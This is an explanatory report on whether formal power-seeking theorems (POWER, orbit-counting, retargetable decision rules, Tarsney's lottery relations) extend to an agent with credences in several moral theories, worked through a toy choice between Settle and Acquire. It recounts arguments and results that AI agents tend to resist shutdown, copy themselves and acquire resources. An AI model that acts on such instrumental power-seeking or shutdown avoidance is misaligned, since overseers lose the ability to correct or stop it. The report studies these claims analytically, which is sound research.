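# Power-seeking theorems applied to agents uncertain between moral theories

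## The question and the concepts it uses

Power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about what ideally rational agents would do in simple model environments. Most later results build on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which proved that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals an agent could have make it optimal to keep a range of options open. Shutdown closes off every option, so most goals also make it optimal to avoid shutdown. The theorems came out of a debate about artificial intelligence, but they apply to any agent that fits the model.

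Moral philosophers have studied a different kind of agent, one that may know all the relevant facts and still be unsure which moral theory is correct. Such an agent divides its belief among several theories. If most goals make power useful, as the power-seeking theorems suggest, and each theory the agent takes seriously supplies a goal, does the agent have reason to gain power for the sake of nearly all of its theories at once? It is not obvious that the theorems apply here, because they consider a large range of possible goals one at a time, while this agent gives weight to several. Still, it sounds plausible that the agent has such a reason. Somebody torn between two forms of utilitarianism and an ethics of duty, for example, might well think that money, influence and time will help whichever view turns out to be right.

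### Instrumental convergence

The idea behind the theorems predates them. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", including self-protection and resource acquisition. By "drives" he meant tendencies that will be present unless designers counteract them. He opened with the example of a chess-playing robot, warning that without special precautions it will resist attempts to turn it off, try to copy itself onto other machines, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the idea its current name, the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some intermediate aims raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom listed self-preservation,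 keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, and noted that people have no drive to file tax returns even though filing serves most people's ends.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that many, if not all, of these aims can be grouped under the heading of power. One of them, keeping one's final goals intact, is hard to reconcile with moral uncertainty, because an agent with that aim would seem not to want to discover that it had been wrong about ethics. Bostrom's discussion suggests an answer. He distinguishes a change in someone's goals from a change in their beliefs about what their goals are, and remarks that people obviously want the second kind of change to remain possible. A morally uncertain agent can have one fixed aim, to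 do what is right, while its beliefs about what that involves change.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. The first is that certain things would help an agent achieve any of a wide range of goals. The second is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom's thesis infers the second from the first, but the first can be true when the second is false. Thorstad has no doubt that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent that acts on moral theories may be especially unlikely to pursue everything that would help it, since many such theories forbid some means however useful the end. This report therefore first asks whether the agent has *a* reason to gain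 power, which other reasons may outweigh.

### States, policies and rewards

Turner and colleagues state their results for a Markov decision process (MDP), a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. An MDP has a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a finite set of actions. At each step the agent takes an action, and the next state follows with fixed probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy specifies which action to take in each state. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and the agent tries to accumulate as much reward over time as it can.

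Reward that comes later may count for less. The discount factor, written γ, is a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies reward once for each step of delay. (Turner and colleagues call it the discount rate.) If the agent starts in state s₀ and its policy then takes it through s₁, s₂ and so on, the value of that policy is

V = E[ R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … ]

where R is the reward function and E is the average over whatever chance there is in the transitions. A policy is optimal for R when no other policy has a higher value. The discount factor matters a good deal in practice. At γ = 0.5, a reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of what it would count for now; at γ = 0.99 it counts for about nine tenths.

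Turner and colleagues describe the environment separately from the goal. They first specify the states, actions and transitions without a reward function, then ask what happens as the reward function varies. This gives a precise meaning to the claim that an action is optimal for "most" goals. It also lets them define POWER, which is roughly the average, over many reward functions, of the best value an agent could attain from a given state.

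Tarsney points out that the model is limited because it assumes that whatever the agent cares about takes the form of separate rewards that add up over time. Many goals do not take this form. Someone may care whether a life has a certain shape, or whether a present act honours a past promise, and a reward assigned to the current state captures neither unless the state records the relevant history.

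### Moral uncertainty, credence and choiceworthiness

*Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is the standard recent treatment of moral uncertainty. In its first example, Alice has £20 and could either have a meal at a pleasant restaurant or pay for four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows exactly what the money would do in each case, so further facts about malaria would not help her. She does not know whether she must give the money away because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are.

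MacAskill and colleagues describe a morally uncertain agent as having credences in several moral theories, T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and the agent's credences sum to 1, though their account doesn't require the numbers to be exact. Each theory assigns each option a choiceworthiness, meaning the strength of the reasons for choosing it. Their book is about what an agent with given credences ought to do. Their default answer is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means choosing the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by the agent's credence in each.

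Moral theories differ in how much information their choiceworthiness rankings contain. Some leave certain pairs of options unranked. Others rank every option but don't specify the size of the gaps between them. A theory with what MacAskill and colleagues call interval-scale choiceworthiness also fixes the relative size of the gaps, so that, for example, the step from the worst option to the middle one is twice the step from the middle one to the best. Its zero point and unit are still arbitrary, so multiplying all its numbers by a positive constant, or adding a constant to them, leaves the theory unchanged. A reward function needs at least this much structure, so a theory that only ranks options would need some addition before it could serve as one.

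A second mismatch is that reward belongs to states, while choiceworthiness belongs to options, which may be single acts or whole plans. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, encountered this when they tried to train software agents that compromise between ethical theories. They noticed that proposals in moral philosophy usually treat an option as a possible world that the agent can simply bring about. An agent in an MDP instead takes small steps, each of which also affects which moral decisions it will face later. This difference is central here because power concerns what an agent will be able to choose later, which a model with only one decision cannot represent.

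### The choice between Settle and Acquire

The following example, which is not from a published source, illustrates the question. An agent in a starting state has two actions, Settle and Acquire. Settle takes it to a waiting state, where it has nothing to decide, and then to outcome A. Acquire takes it to a resource-rich state, where it must choose between outcomes B and C. All transitions are certain, and an agent that reaches an outcome stays there. The agent has credence in three moral theories, each of which gives 1 to one outcome and 0 to everything else.

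| Theory | Outcome A (by Settle) | Outcome B (by Acquire) | Outcome C (by Acquire) | All other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| T2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| T3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The founder of a charity might choose between committing a bequest to one cause now and spending some years building an institution that could then serve either of two other causes.

The waiting state makes both routes take the same number of steps. Without it, an impatient agent might prefer Settle merely because A came sooner. The resource-rich state has no value in itself on any of the three theories, so any reason to reach it is instrumental. Acquire gives up A for good, so T1 favours Settle, while T2 and T3 favour Acquire for the sake of different outcomes. If the resource-rich state led to A as well as to B and C, none of the theories would count against Acquire.

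By putting a 1 in each row, the table makes the substantial assumption that getting things right by the standard of T1 matters exactly as much as getting them right by the standard of T2. Ecoffet and Lehman give the example of one theory measured in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", where a weighted sum would give the second far too much influence just because of its units. They doubt that theories as different as utilitarianism and an ethics of duty have a common scale at all. The table assumes one to isolate the effect of power.

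### Whose uncertainty

The power-seeking theorems use a probability distribution over reward functions, and a morally uncertain agent has credences over moral theories. The two look similar mathematically but were introduced to describe different things. Turner and colleagues introduce their distribution as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function", so the uncertainty belongs to an observer, such as an engineer who is about to deploy a system and does not know exactly what it will optimise. Tarsney likewise uses randomly generated goals to represent ignorance about what an agent ultimately wants. In both cases, the agent itself has no doubt about its goal.

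Thorstad restates the model of Turner and colleagues and describes the distribution as agents' credences over possible reward functions. This is mathematically acceptable, since a probability distribution obeys the same rules whoever holds it. On his wording, the theorems would seem to be about uncertain agents from the start, which would partly answer the question of whether they apply to such agents.

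The example shows why more work is needed to apply the theorems to a morally uncertain agent. Suppose three agents are each certain of a different theory. The agent certain of T1 settles. The agents certain of T2 and T3 both acquire, and from the resource-rich state one goes on to B and the other to C. An observer who knows only that some agent is one of these three can count the cases and see that more of them acquire than settle. Now suppose a single agent has some credence in each theory. If it acquires, it will have to choose between B and C at the resource-rich state, and how useful that choice is to it depends on whether it will by then have a better idea of which theory is right. The observer's count leaves this out, because each of the three agents was certain of its theory from the start.

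### What is open, and what needs testing

A further, limited search of preprints in October 2026 found no published proof that the power-seeking theorems apply to a single agent with credences in several moral theories, though it may have missed one. The closest precedent it found is the work of Ecoffet and Lehman, who treat each theory's choiceworthiness as reward in an MDP and hold the agent's credences fixed. They built this model of moral uncertainty to find workable training methods, which they tested on versions of the trolley problem.

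*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019), by contrast, conjectures that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not set out to disempower others unless those others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The paper reasons that an agent unsure of the right course is more likely to tolerate the agency of others than one that is sure, and cites the moral certainty of totalitarian movements as a parallel. It offers no proof. The conjecture does not strictly contradict the idea that uncertain agents have reason to gain power, since an agent could build up resources and leave everybody else's alone. But it shows that reasonable people could start from moral uncertainty and expect opposite behaviour.

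Whether the theorems carry over depends on three assumptions, the first of which is environmental symmetry. In the example, if we swap the labels of A and B, and those of the waiting state and the resource-rich state, Settle's only route becomes one of Acquire's two routes. Acquire therefore contains a copy of everything Settle offers, plus a second route. The theorems need this kind of match. The example has it because it is so simple, but a real choice between a modest course and a powerful one may not.

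The agent must also be farsighted. Turner and colleagues show that optimal agents tend to head for larger sets of final states, assuming that the agent maximises average reward, which amounts to letting γ approach 1. An agent that cared only about the next step would be indifferent between the waiting state and the resource-rich state, since every theory gives both 0. Some moral theories may be shortsighted in something like this way, if they mainly require that one act rightly now.

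The last assumption concerns the distribution over theories. In the theorems, "most" refers to a count of the ways of assigning the same rewards to different states. An actual agent has one particular set of credences, which may not be typical. If nearly all of its credence is in T1, it has very little reason to choose Acquire, even if the great majority of other possible agents would.

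## What the power-seeking theorems prove

In the previous section's example, two of the three theories favour Acquire and one favours Settle. The power-seeking theorems generalise such counts to any environment with the right structure. They differ in how they model the environment, how they define power, and how strong their conclusions are. Turner and colleagues give the most detailed version, and the other results are easiest to follow after theirs.

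### Options as visit distributions

Turner and colleagues use *visit distributions* to describe what an agent can do without mentioning its goals. A visit distribution records how much discounted time a policy spends in each state. A visit *t* steps from now counts for γᵗ. At γ = 0.9, an agent that chooses Settle spends 1 unit in the starting state, 0.9 in the waiting state and 8.1 in outcome A, where it stays for good. The total is always 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here.

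The value of a policy is then the sum, over all states, of each state's reward multiplied by the discounted time the policy spends there. In the example, three visit distributions are available from the starting state, one ending in each outcome, and they are the same for every reward function. A set of visit distributions thus formally represents an agent's options.

Turner and colleagues call a visit distribution *non-dominated* if it is the single best one for some reward function at some discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. Their theorems can ignore all other visit distributions. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two states for ever, the theorems can ignore alternating between them, because that is never better than staying in whichever state has the higher reward.

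### POWER and optimality probability

Turner and colleagues use POWER to measure an agent's ability to achieve a range of goals. They start from the average of the best attainable value and make two corrections. They subtract the reward for the state the agent is already in, since it has no control over that, and they rescale the result so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V\*(s, γ) − R(s) ]

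Here V\* is the value of an optimal policy, and E is the average over the distribution of reward functions.

The main example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right, or enter a terminal state that it can never leave. Going left leads through a junction to two states, L1 and L2. The agent can stay at L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it has to return to L1 at the next step. Going right leads through another junction to R1 and R2, and the agent can stay at either or move between them.

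Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. At the terminal state the agent receives the same reward forever, so POWER is 1/2, the average of a single draw. At R1 the agent can spend all its future steps in the better of two states, so POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. L1 has an intermediate POWER of (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), which is about 0.61 when γ is 0.5 and falls towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1. L1 has less POWER than R1 because, when L2 has the higher reward, the agent can only be there every other step.

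These figures depend on the distribution. If we were certain that all the reward was at the terminal state, that state would have the most POWER. So we cannot conclude from the figures alone that R1 is more powerful than the terminal state in a sense that doesn't depend on what the agent probably wants.

POWER is also not a prediction of what an agent will do. For that, Turner and colleagues define the *optimality probability* of an action, which is the probability, over the distribution of reward functions, that some optimal policy takes it. With independent uniform rewards, a very farsighted agent choosing between Settle and Acquire would head for the best of the three outcomes. Acquire would therefore have an optimality probability of 2/3 and Settle one of 1/3. (This figure is a fresh calculation, not one from the paper.)

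An action can lead to a more powerful state and still be less likely to be optimal. Turner and colleagues give an example in a small environment with uniformly distributed rewards. Going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. But north has an optimality probability of 1/3, against 2/3 for north-east, because for most reward functions the more powerful state is a detour. They explain that POWER depends on the average of the best attainable value, while optimality probability behaves more like a median. A state can have a high average because it is extremely useful for a few goals.

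### The relabelling argument

Since everything so far depends on the choice of distribution, the theorems start from any distribution and compare it with its relabellings. A relabelling permutes the rewards among the states. The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all its relabellings. The orbit of a distribution is the set of distributions produced by applying the same relabelling to every reward function in it while keeping their probabilities. For instance, if a reward function gives 1 to a single state and 0 to the others, its orbit has one member for each state.

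An inequality between two quantities f₁ and f₂ holds *for most* distributions, in the sense of Turner and colleagues, when in every orbit

number of members with f₁ > f₂  ≥  number of members with f₁ < f₂

They compare this to a vote among the members of each orbit, which the favoured option can win or draw but never lose.

The proof depends on one set of options containing a *copy* of another. We can swap states in pairs, leaving any others where they are, so that every visit distribution in the smaller set becomes one in the larger set. If we swap L1 with R1 and L2 with R2, everything the agent can do from L1 becomes something it can do from R1. The reverse isn't true, because the agent can stay at R2 but not at L2.

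Now take any reward function for which L1 is strictly better than R1, and relabel it with the same swap. Writing V for the best attainable value, we get

V(R1, relabelled) ≥ V(L1, original) > V(R1, original) ≥ V(L1, relabelled)

The first step holds because R1 contains a copy of everything L1 offered, and the swap moves the rewards to those copies. We assumed the middle step. The last step holds because L1's options after the swap are worth exactly what their copies at R1 were worth before it, and R1's best option was worth at least that much. So the swap turns a reward function that favours L1 into one that favours R1. It never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each one that favours L1 has its own counterpart that favours R1. At least as many reward functions therefore favour R1 as favour L1.

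This chain also implies that the relabelled reward function favours R1 by at least as much as the original favoured L1, so the argument gives slightly more than a comparison of how many reward functions favour each.

### What holds at every discount factor

Proposition 6.6 of Turner and colleagues applies this argument to POWER. Suppose one state offers a copy of every non-dominated visit distribution available at another. Then, at every discount factor γ from 0 to 1, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most distributions in which rewards have upper and lower limits. If the first state also offers a non-dominated visit distribution outside the copy, and γ is strictly between 0 and 1, then it is not true that the second state has at least as much POWER as the first for most of these distributions. This extra condition is needed because two equivalent states would each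 have at least as much POWER as the other.

Proposition 6.9 turns from states to actions. It requires the visit distributions that begin with one action to contain a copy of those that begin with another, and then draws two conclusions, each with a further condition:

- The first action leads to at least as much POWER for most distributions, if the second action can never bring the agent back to the state where it is choosing.
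- The first action is at least as likely to be optimal for most distributions, if the agent can only reach the states that follow either action by taking one of those two actions (or an equivalent one) straight away.

The second condition ensures that no third action leads to the resource-rich state. If one did, Acquire might not be the best way to get there, and comparing Acquire with Settle would no longer determine whether Acquire is optimal. As before, an extra non-dominated option rules out the reverse claim when γ is strictly between 0 and 1.

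The choice between Settle and Acquire meets all these conditions. The swap of labels from the previous section provides the copy, Settle never leads back to the start, there is no third action, and the route to C is left over. So for most distributions, Acquire leads to at least as much POWER as Settle and is at least as likely to be optimal, whatever the discount factor. This holds only because the waiting state makes the two routes match step by step. Turner and colleagues say the symmetries that both propositions need are hard to satisfy.

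### What holds only for average reward

Their remaining results need less symmetry, because they concern only where the agent ends up. They apply to an agent that maximises its average reward over an unlimited future, so the states it passes through on the way don't affect its choice. In place of visit distributions, Turner and colleagues use *recurrent state distributions*, which give the share of time an agent spends in each state in the long run. The example has three of these, in which the agent spends all its time at A, at B or at C.

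Theorem 6.13 compares two sets of recurrent state distributions that the agent can reach from the same state. If the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, then for most distributions over reward functions, ending up in the larger set is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up in the smaller. The theorem also requires that neither set share any states with the remaining non-dominated recurrent state distributions. The length of the routes and the states they pass through do not matter. We could remove the waiting state from the example, or add ten more, and the theorem would still apply.

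Corollary 6.14 covers the simplest case, where the agent can reach at least two states in which it could stay for ever. Given any one of these states, for most distributions, ending up somewhere else is at least as likely to be optimal as ending up there. If there are three or more such states, the reverse claim fails. The corollary compares one such state with all the others put together, so it applies equally to attractive and unattractive ones. It implies that a robot will tend not to idle for ever at one particular spot in a room, but not that it will avoid crossing that spot.

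Shutdown is different because the agent cannot leave it. If shutdown is a terminal state, an agent that tends not to end up there must tend not to enter it at all. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man. When going left means immediate death and going right leaves thousands of possible long-run futures, most reward functions make it optimal not to go left, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

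This conclusion does not automatically extend to an agent that discounts the future slightly. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes smoothly as γ approaches 1, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount factors close enough to 1. They leave to future work how the probability that an action is optimal under average reward relates to that probability when γ is just below 1.

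### Decision rules other than maximisation

All of these results are about optimal policies. An agent with credence in several moral theories may not act optimally according to any of them, so it matters how much the argument relies on optimality. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that it does so less than one might expect. The paper's results require *retargetability*, which means that we can redirect the agent's choices by changing some parameter, such as its utility function (an assignment of numbers to outcomes).

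Their toy case is a version of Pac-Man with three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry, and eating an apple. The player must stay alive to reach either fruit. Suppose the outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in one of six possible orders. An agent that picks the best outcome chooses the ghost in the two orders that give the ghost 10, and a fruit in the other four. Whenever a utility function makes the agent choose the ghost, swapping the ghost's utility with either fruit's makes the agent choose that fruit instead.

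The general theorem covers any two sets of outcomes, A and B (unrelated to the outcomes A and B in the earlier example), and any decision rule that takes a parameter. Suppose there are n relabellings, each of which turns any parameter that favours A into one that favours B, and that the resulting parameters are all different. Then every orbit contains at least n times as many parameters that favour B as favour A. The proof is the same pairing argument as before, except that each parameter that favours A is now paired with n different parameters that favour B.

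It follows that at least n/(n + 1) of each orbit favours B or is neutral. With one relabelling, the minimum is one-half, which Turner and colleagues had already established. In the Pac-Man case n is 2, so the minimum is two-thirds. Turner and Tadepalli also consider the first move in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player can go down or take one of four other actions. For an agent that picks the action with the highest immediate reward, n is 4, so at least four-fifths of each orbit is neutral or favours an action other than going down. Turner (2022) summarises the result in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, saying that a greater proportion of parameter settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. The result shows only that the guaranteed minimum increases, because the actual proportion could already be high when n is small.

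Many decision rules meet the requirement. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for agents that choose the best outcome, agents that choose the worst, agents that choose better outcomes with higher probability, and satisficers, which pick at random from the outcomes above some threshold. More generally, they prove it for any rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. The theorem does not apply to a rule that always picks the ghost, whatever the utilities are, because that rule is not retargetable.

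The larger set must contain n copies of the smaller one, and having more options is not enough. Suppose one action leads to outcome 1 for certain, while another offers a choice between two gambles on outcomes 2 and 3, one with odds of 60 to 40 and the other with odds of 40 to 60. The second action offers more options. But if the three utilities are 10, 9 and 0 in some order, the certain outcome is better whenever its utility is 10 or 9, because neither gamble is then worth more than 6. The action with fewer options is therefore better in four of the six possible orders. Swapping outcomes cannot turn a certainty into a gamble, so the larger set contains no copy of the smaller one and the theorem does not apply.

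### Resources spread across regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), an earlier paper, deals with resources more directly than either of these. It models a universe made up of separate regions, each in some state. At each step the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to the final state of each region and tries to maximize the sum of these values.

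The question is what the agent will do in a region it does not care about at all. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call an action *null* if it produces no new resources. They call a plan for one region a *cheap lunch* if it may need resources to start but never uses them up, and includes at least one action that is not null. They illustrate the general idea with solar panels, which eventually generate as much energy as it took to make them.

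Their first theorem shows that if the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with some optimal plan for everywhere else, then at least one optimal plan produces resources from that region. This is a weak conclusion, since other optimal plans might leave the region alone. The second theorem adds the condition that the region's resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them. Every optimal plan then takes resource-producing action in the region.

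The third theorem drops the assumption that the agent is indifferent to the region. If the extra value that the region's resources bring elsewhere exceeds the difference in value between the region's best and worst states, every optimal plan still takes resource-producing action there. For example, suppose the resources would raise the best attainable value elsewhere from 10 to 14. If the region's states differ in value by at most 3, the agent will take the resources. If they differ by as much as 5, the theorem doesn't determine what the agent will do.

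In a toy universe, each region is a row of bits, and the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1, with more weight on some regions than on others. It can destroy a bit to gain a unit of energy, or use a unit of energy to flip one. If the agent gives a region no weight, and the other regions contain at least as many zeros as that region has bits, then every optimal plan destroys all or all but one of the region's bits. If the agent gives the region some weight, at most one of its bits is still 0 at the end, and the rest are either 1 or destroyed.

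These theorems establish what any agent will do if its values and environment meet the conditions, so they don't require counting goals or deciding which ones are typical. But they assume a good deal about the environment. Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that dividing it into independent regions is not entirely realistic, and that their agent is more or less omniscient. Their model also attaches value only to the final states of regions, so, like a reward on states, it can leave out moral objections to how the agent obtained its resources.

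### Power as a wider range of lotteries

Tarsney tries to avoid assumptions of this sort. His agent faces a finite decision tree, in which some branches depend on its choices and others on chance, and every path ends in one of at least three possible outcomes. The agent has some utility function over outcomes and maximises expected utility. Each strategy available from a given point leads to a *lottery*, meaning a probability for each outcome. The agent has more power when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

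Turner and colleagues count relabellings, whereas Tarsney imagines an agent with a randomly generated utility function. He makes only three assumptions about how it is generated. First, every relabelling of an assignment of utilities is as likely as the original. Second, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability. Third, the agent almost certainly cares about something, meaning that utility functions that treat all outcomes alike have probability zero. When two options are equally good, the agent chooses between them at random.

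He then considers four ways in which one position could be more powerful than another, and proves a different guarantee for each.

| Relation | What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other position offers, and some others | Is more likely to choose it than the other |
| Interiority | A range that extends beyond the other's lotteries in every direction | Chooses it with probability 1 |
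| Permuted inclusion | The same as inclusion, after relabelling the outcomes | Is at least as likely to choose it as the other |
| Permuted interiority | The same as interiority, after relabelling the outcomes | Is more likely to choose it than the other |

Inclusion gives only a tendency because the agent may have no use for the extra lotteries. If its favourite lottery is available in both positions, it has no reason to prefer the more powerful one. Under interiority, the agent can always improve on its favourite lottery from the weaker position, because the stronger position lets it move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Tarsney suggests that money or energy might come close to satisfying interiority if it makes an agent more effective at whatever it sets out to do. He also points out that, under interiority, any agent that cares about something would run at least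 a small risk of a bad outcome to reach the stronger position.

These first two results may seem too obvious to be interesting, and Tarsney concedes that they are elementary. He discusses a similar remark by the philosopher Gallow, who notes that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. Tarsney also accepts a more serious limitation, which is that the results rarely apply. Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so the lotteries available in one position are seldom a subset of those available in another.

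The two permuted relations cover more cases, since the more powerful position only has to match the weaker one's pattern of outcomes, not the outcomes themselves. Permuted inclusion gives the weakest guarantee, and Tarsney shows why with an example. Going up leads to a lottery with a 1/2 chance of outcome 1, a 1/3 chance of outcome 2 and a 1/6 chance of outcome 3. Going down allows a choice between two lotteries. One swaps the chances of outcomes 1 and 2, and the other gives outcome 1 a 1/6 chance and outcome 2 a 2/3 chance. So going down offers a permuted copy of the lottery from going up, plus another lottery. But an agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 will go up, and one with the opposite preference will go down. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra option doesn't make the agent more likely to go down.

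Choosing Acquire over Settle is a case of permuted inclusion, because swapping A with B makes what Settle offers part of what Acquire offers. It isn't a case of permuted interiority, because B is at the edge of what Acquire offers. Tarsney's general result therefore shows only that a random agent is at least as likely to choose Acquire. In this example, the agent is strictly more likely to choose it, because each of the three outcomes is equally likely to be its single favourite and two of them require Acquire. If the resource-rich state led to A as well, this would be a case of inclusion. An agent that never ranked two outcomes equally would then choose Acquire with a probability of 5/6, which is the 2/3 chance that B or C is best plus half of the 1/3 chance that A is. (Both calculations are new to this report.) Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power could give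 guarantees like these in every case.

### What "most" counts

The word "most" in these theorems is easy to misread. I illustrate its meaning with a count that does not come from a published source. Suppose a reward function gives 1 to one state and 0 to the others. The choice between Settle and Acquire has six states, so the function's orbit has six members.

| State that has the reward of 1 | Better action, γ strictly between 0 and 1 | Better action, average reward only |
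|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Neither | Neither |
| Waiting state | Settle | Neither |
| Resource-rich state | Acquire | Neither |
| Outcome A | Settle | Settle |
| Outcome B | Acquire | Acquire |
| Outcome C | Acquire | Acquire |

With discounting, Acquire wins three to two, with one tie. With average reward, it wins two to one, with three ties. The two-to-one ratio that Turner and Tadepalli's theorem gives for two copies therefore holds for average reward but not for discounting. The results differ because the orbit includes goals of simply being in the waiting state or the resource-rich state, and a discounting agent with one of those goals cares about the route.

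Ties count for neither side, so "most" does not have to mean more than half. For example, Turner and Tadepalli's satisficer in the Pac-Man case, with a threshold of 3, is certain to choose a fruit in two of the six orders of utilities. In the other four, the ghost and one of the fruits both pass the threshold, and the satisficer is equally likely to choose either. No order strictly favours the ghost, so "most" of the orbit counts as favouring the fruits, even though only a third of it strictly does.

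The inequality has to hold in every orbit separately, which makes it a stronger claim than one about the whole collection of reward functions. But it does not determine which members of an orbit form the majority. Turner and colleagues note that even if state A has more POWER than state B for most distributions, and B has more than state C for most distributions, the full ranking of A over B over C may not hold for most distributions.

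The theorems also count every member of an orbit equally, though Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that some members may be more likely than others to be the actual goal. If a distribution treats all states alike, as independent uniform rewards do, its orbit has only one member, and the favoured option must do at least as well under that distribution. Otherwise, the option favoured by the count can be less likely to be the better choice. Suppose that, in the example above, a reward on outcome A were five times as likely as a reward on any other single state. With discounting, the count would still be three to two for Acquire, but Settle would be twice as likely as Acquire to be the better choice.

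## How to express moral credences in the theorems' terms

The power-seeking theorems allow any probability distribution over reward functions, including very uneven ones, so the distribution can represent an agent's moral credences. Interpreting the result is harder than writing the credences in this form, because what the agent does also depends on its rule for acting on its credences. Different rules correspond to different quantities in the theorems.

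### Theories as reward vectors

If we list the states in a fixed order, we can write a reward function as a vector with one number for each state. Each moral theory Tᵢ supplies a reward vector rᵢ, whose entries are the choiceworthiness that the theory assigns to each state. The agent's credence in the theory, cᵢ, becomes the probability of that vector. Together, the vectors and their probabilities form a distribution D over reward functions.

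In the choice between Settle and Acquire, r₁, r₂ and r₃ assign 1 to outcomes A, B and C respectively. If the agent's credences in T1, T2 and T3 are 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, D assigns those probabilities to r₁, r₂ and r₃. This D meets the conditions of every theorem. The results about POWER require bounded rewards, which a finite list of theories with finite values always has. All the calculations about this choice below are original to this report.

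Some moral theories are harder to translate. Ecoffet and Lehman let choiceworthiness depend on the current state, the action and the next state, so a theory can assign lower choiceworthiness to an action because it is a lie. In the model of Turner and colleagues, this requires an extra state such as "has just lied", which enlarges the environment and may break a symmetry that the theorems require. Turner and Tadepalli's framework is more flexible. It allows an outcome to be a whole trajectory, so a theory could rank one history above another because the agent kept a promise in it.

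Theories that only rank options don't supply the numbers a reward vector needs. Ecoffet and Lehman mention a proposal by MacAskill to use the Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how many others it beats. A theory that ranked A above B and B above C would give them 2, 1 and 0. These scores depend on which options are available, so the theory's reward vector could change just because the agent gained a new option. That is awkward in a study of power, which means having more options.

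Ecoffet and Lehman also mention the view that a lexicographic ordering suits many of these theories better. Such an ordering ranks options by one consideration first and uses others only to break ties. The theorems' reward functions cannot represent it, so a duty that no amount of good could outweigh has to appear as a very large penalty.

### What changes when the distribution belongs to the agent

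Thorstad describes the distribution as agents' own credences, but at one point writes of credences "we might have" about reward. The proofs work either way, though what optimality probability, POWER and relabelling mean depends on whose credences they are.

Suppose an agent is certain of one of the three theories, and an observer who doesn't know which one gives them probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. Acquire has an optimality probability of 0.60, so the observer should be 60% confident that the agent will acquire. If these are instead one agent's own credences, 0.60 is its credence that acquiring is the right way to begin, not the probability that it will acquire. Its credences, its decision rule and what it expects to learn determine what it will do, and under some rules it would settle.

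The meaning of POWER changes more. For the observer, POWER averages over possible agents, each of which knows its own goal and pursues it as well as possible. When applied to the uncertain agent, the same average assumes that the agent will pursue whichever theory is correct, which it can do reliably only if it finds out which one that is.

Turner and colleagues discuss a related problem in an appendix. There is a policy under which you choose the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that you have the power to win the lottery. They therefore define a version of POWER that uses the policy an agent would actually follow for each reward function, which may not be the optimal one. They have in mind an agent that doesn't yet know how its environment works, but an agent that never learns which moral theory is correct is in much the same position. Some policy serves the correct theory,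 but the agent can't tell which one, so it does the same thing whichever theory is correct.

To an observer, the relabelled distributions are other expectations one might have had about an agent, but to the agent they are also moral outlooks that it doesn't hold. Thorstad says that an agent with known values maximises those values, not relabelled versions of them. A majority of relabellings therefore gives the agent no reason to do anything. Any reason it has to gain power must come from its own credences and its rule for acting on them.

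### Four ways to decide

Three rules are common in discussions of moral uncertainty. Under *My Favourite Theory*, the agent follows the theory it has most credence in. Under *My Favourite Option*, it chooses the option that is most likely, by its credences, to be right. Under *maximising expected choiceworthiness* (MEC), it chooses the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across the theories, weighted by its credence in each.

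MEC's recommendation depends on what the agent will learn. The table gives results for an agent that learns nothing and for one that learns which theory is correct as soon as it reaches the waiting state or the resource-rich state, in time to choose between B and C. The next section covers partial learning. Every outcome is two steps away, so discounting multiplies all the expected values by the same factor, γ²/(1 − γ), which the table omits.

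| Decision rule | Quantity in the theorems | Settle | Acquire | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Best value on the reward vector r₁ | 1 | 0 | Settle |
| My Favourite Option | Optimality probability | 0.40 | 0.60 | Acquire |
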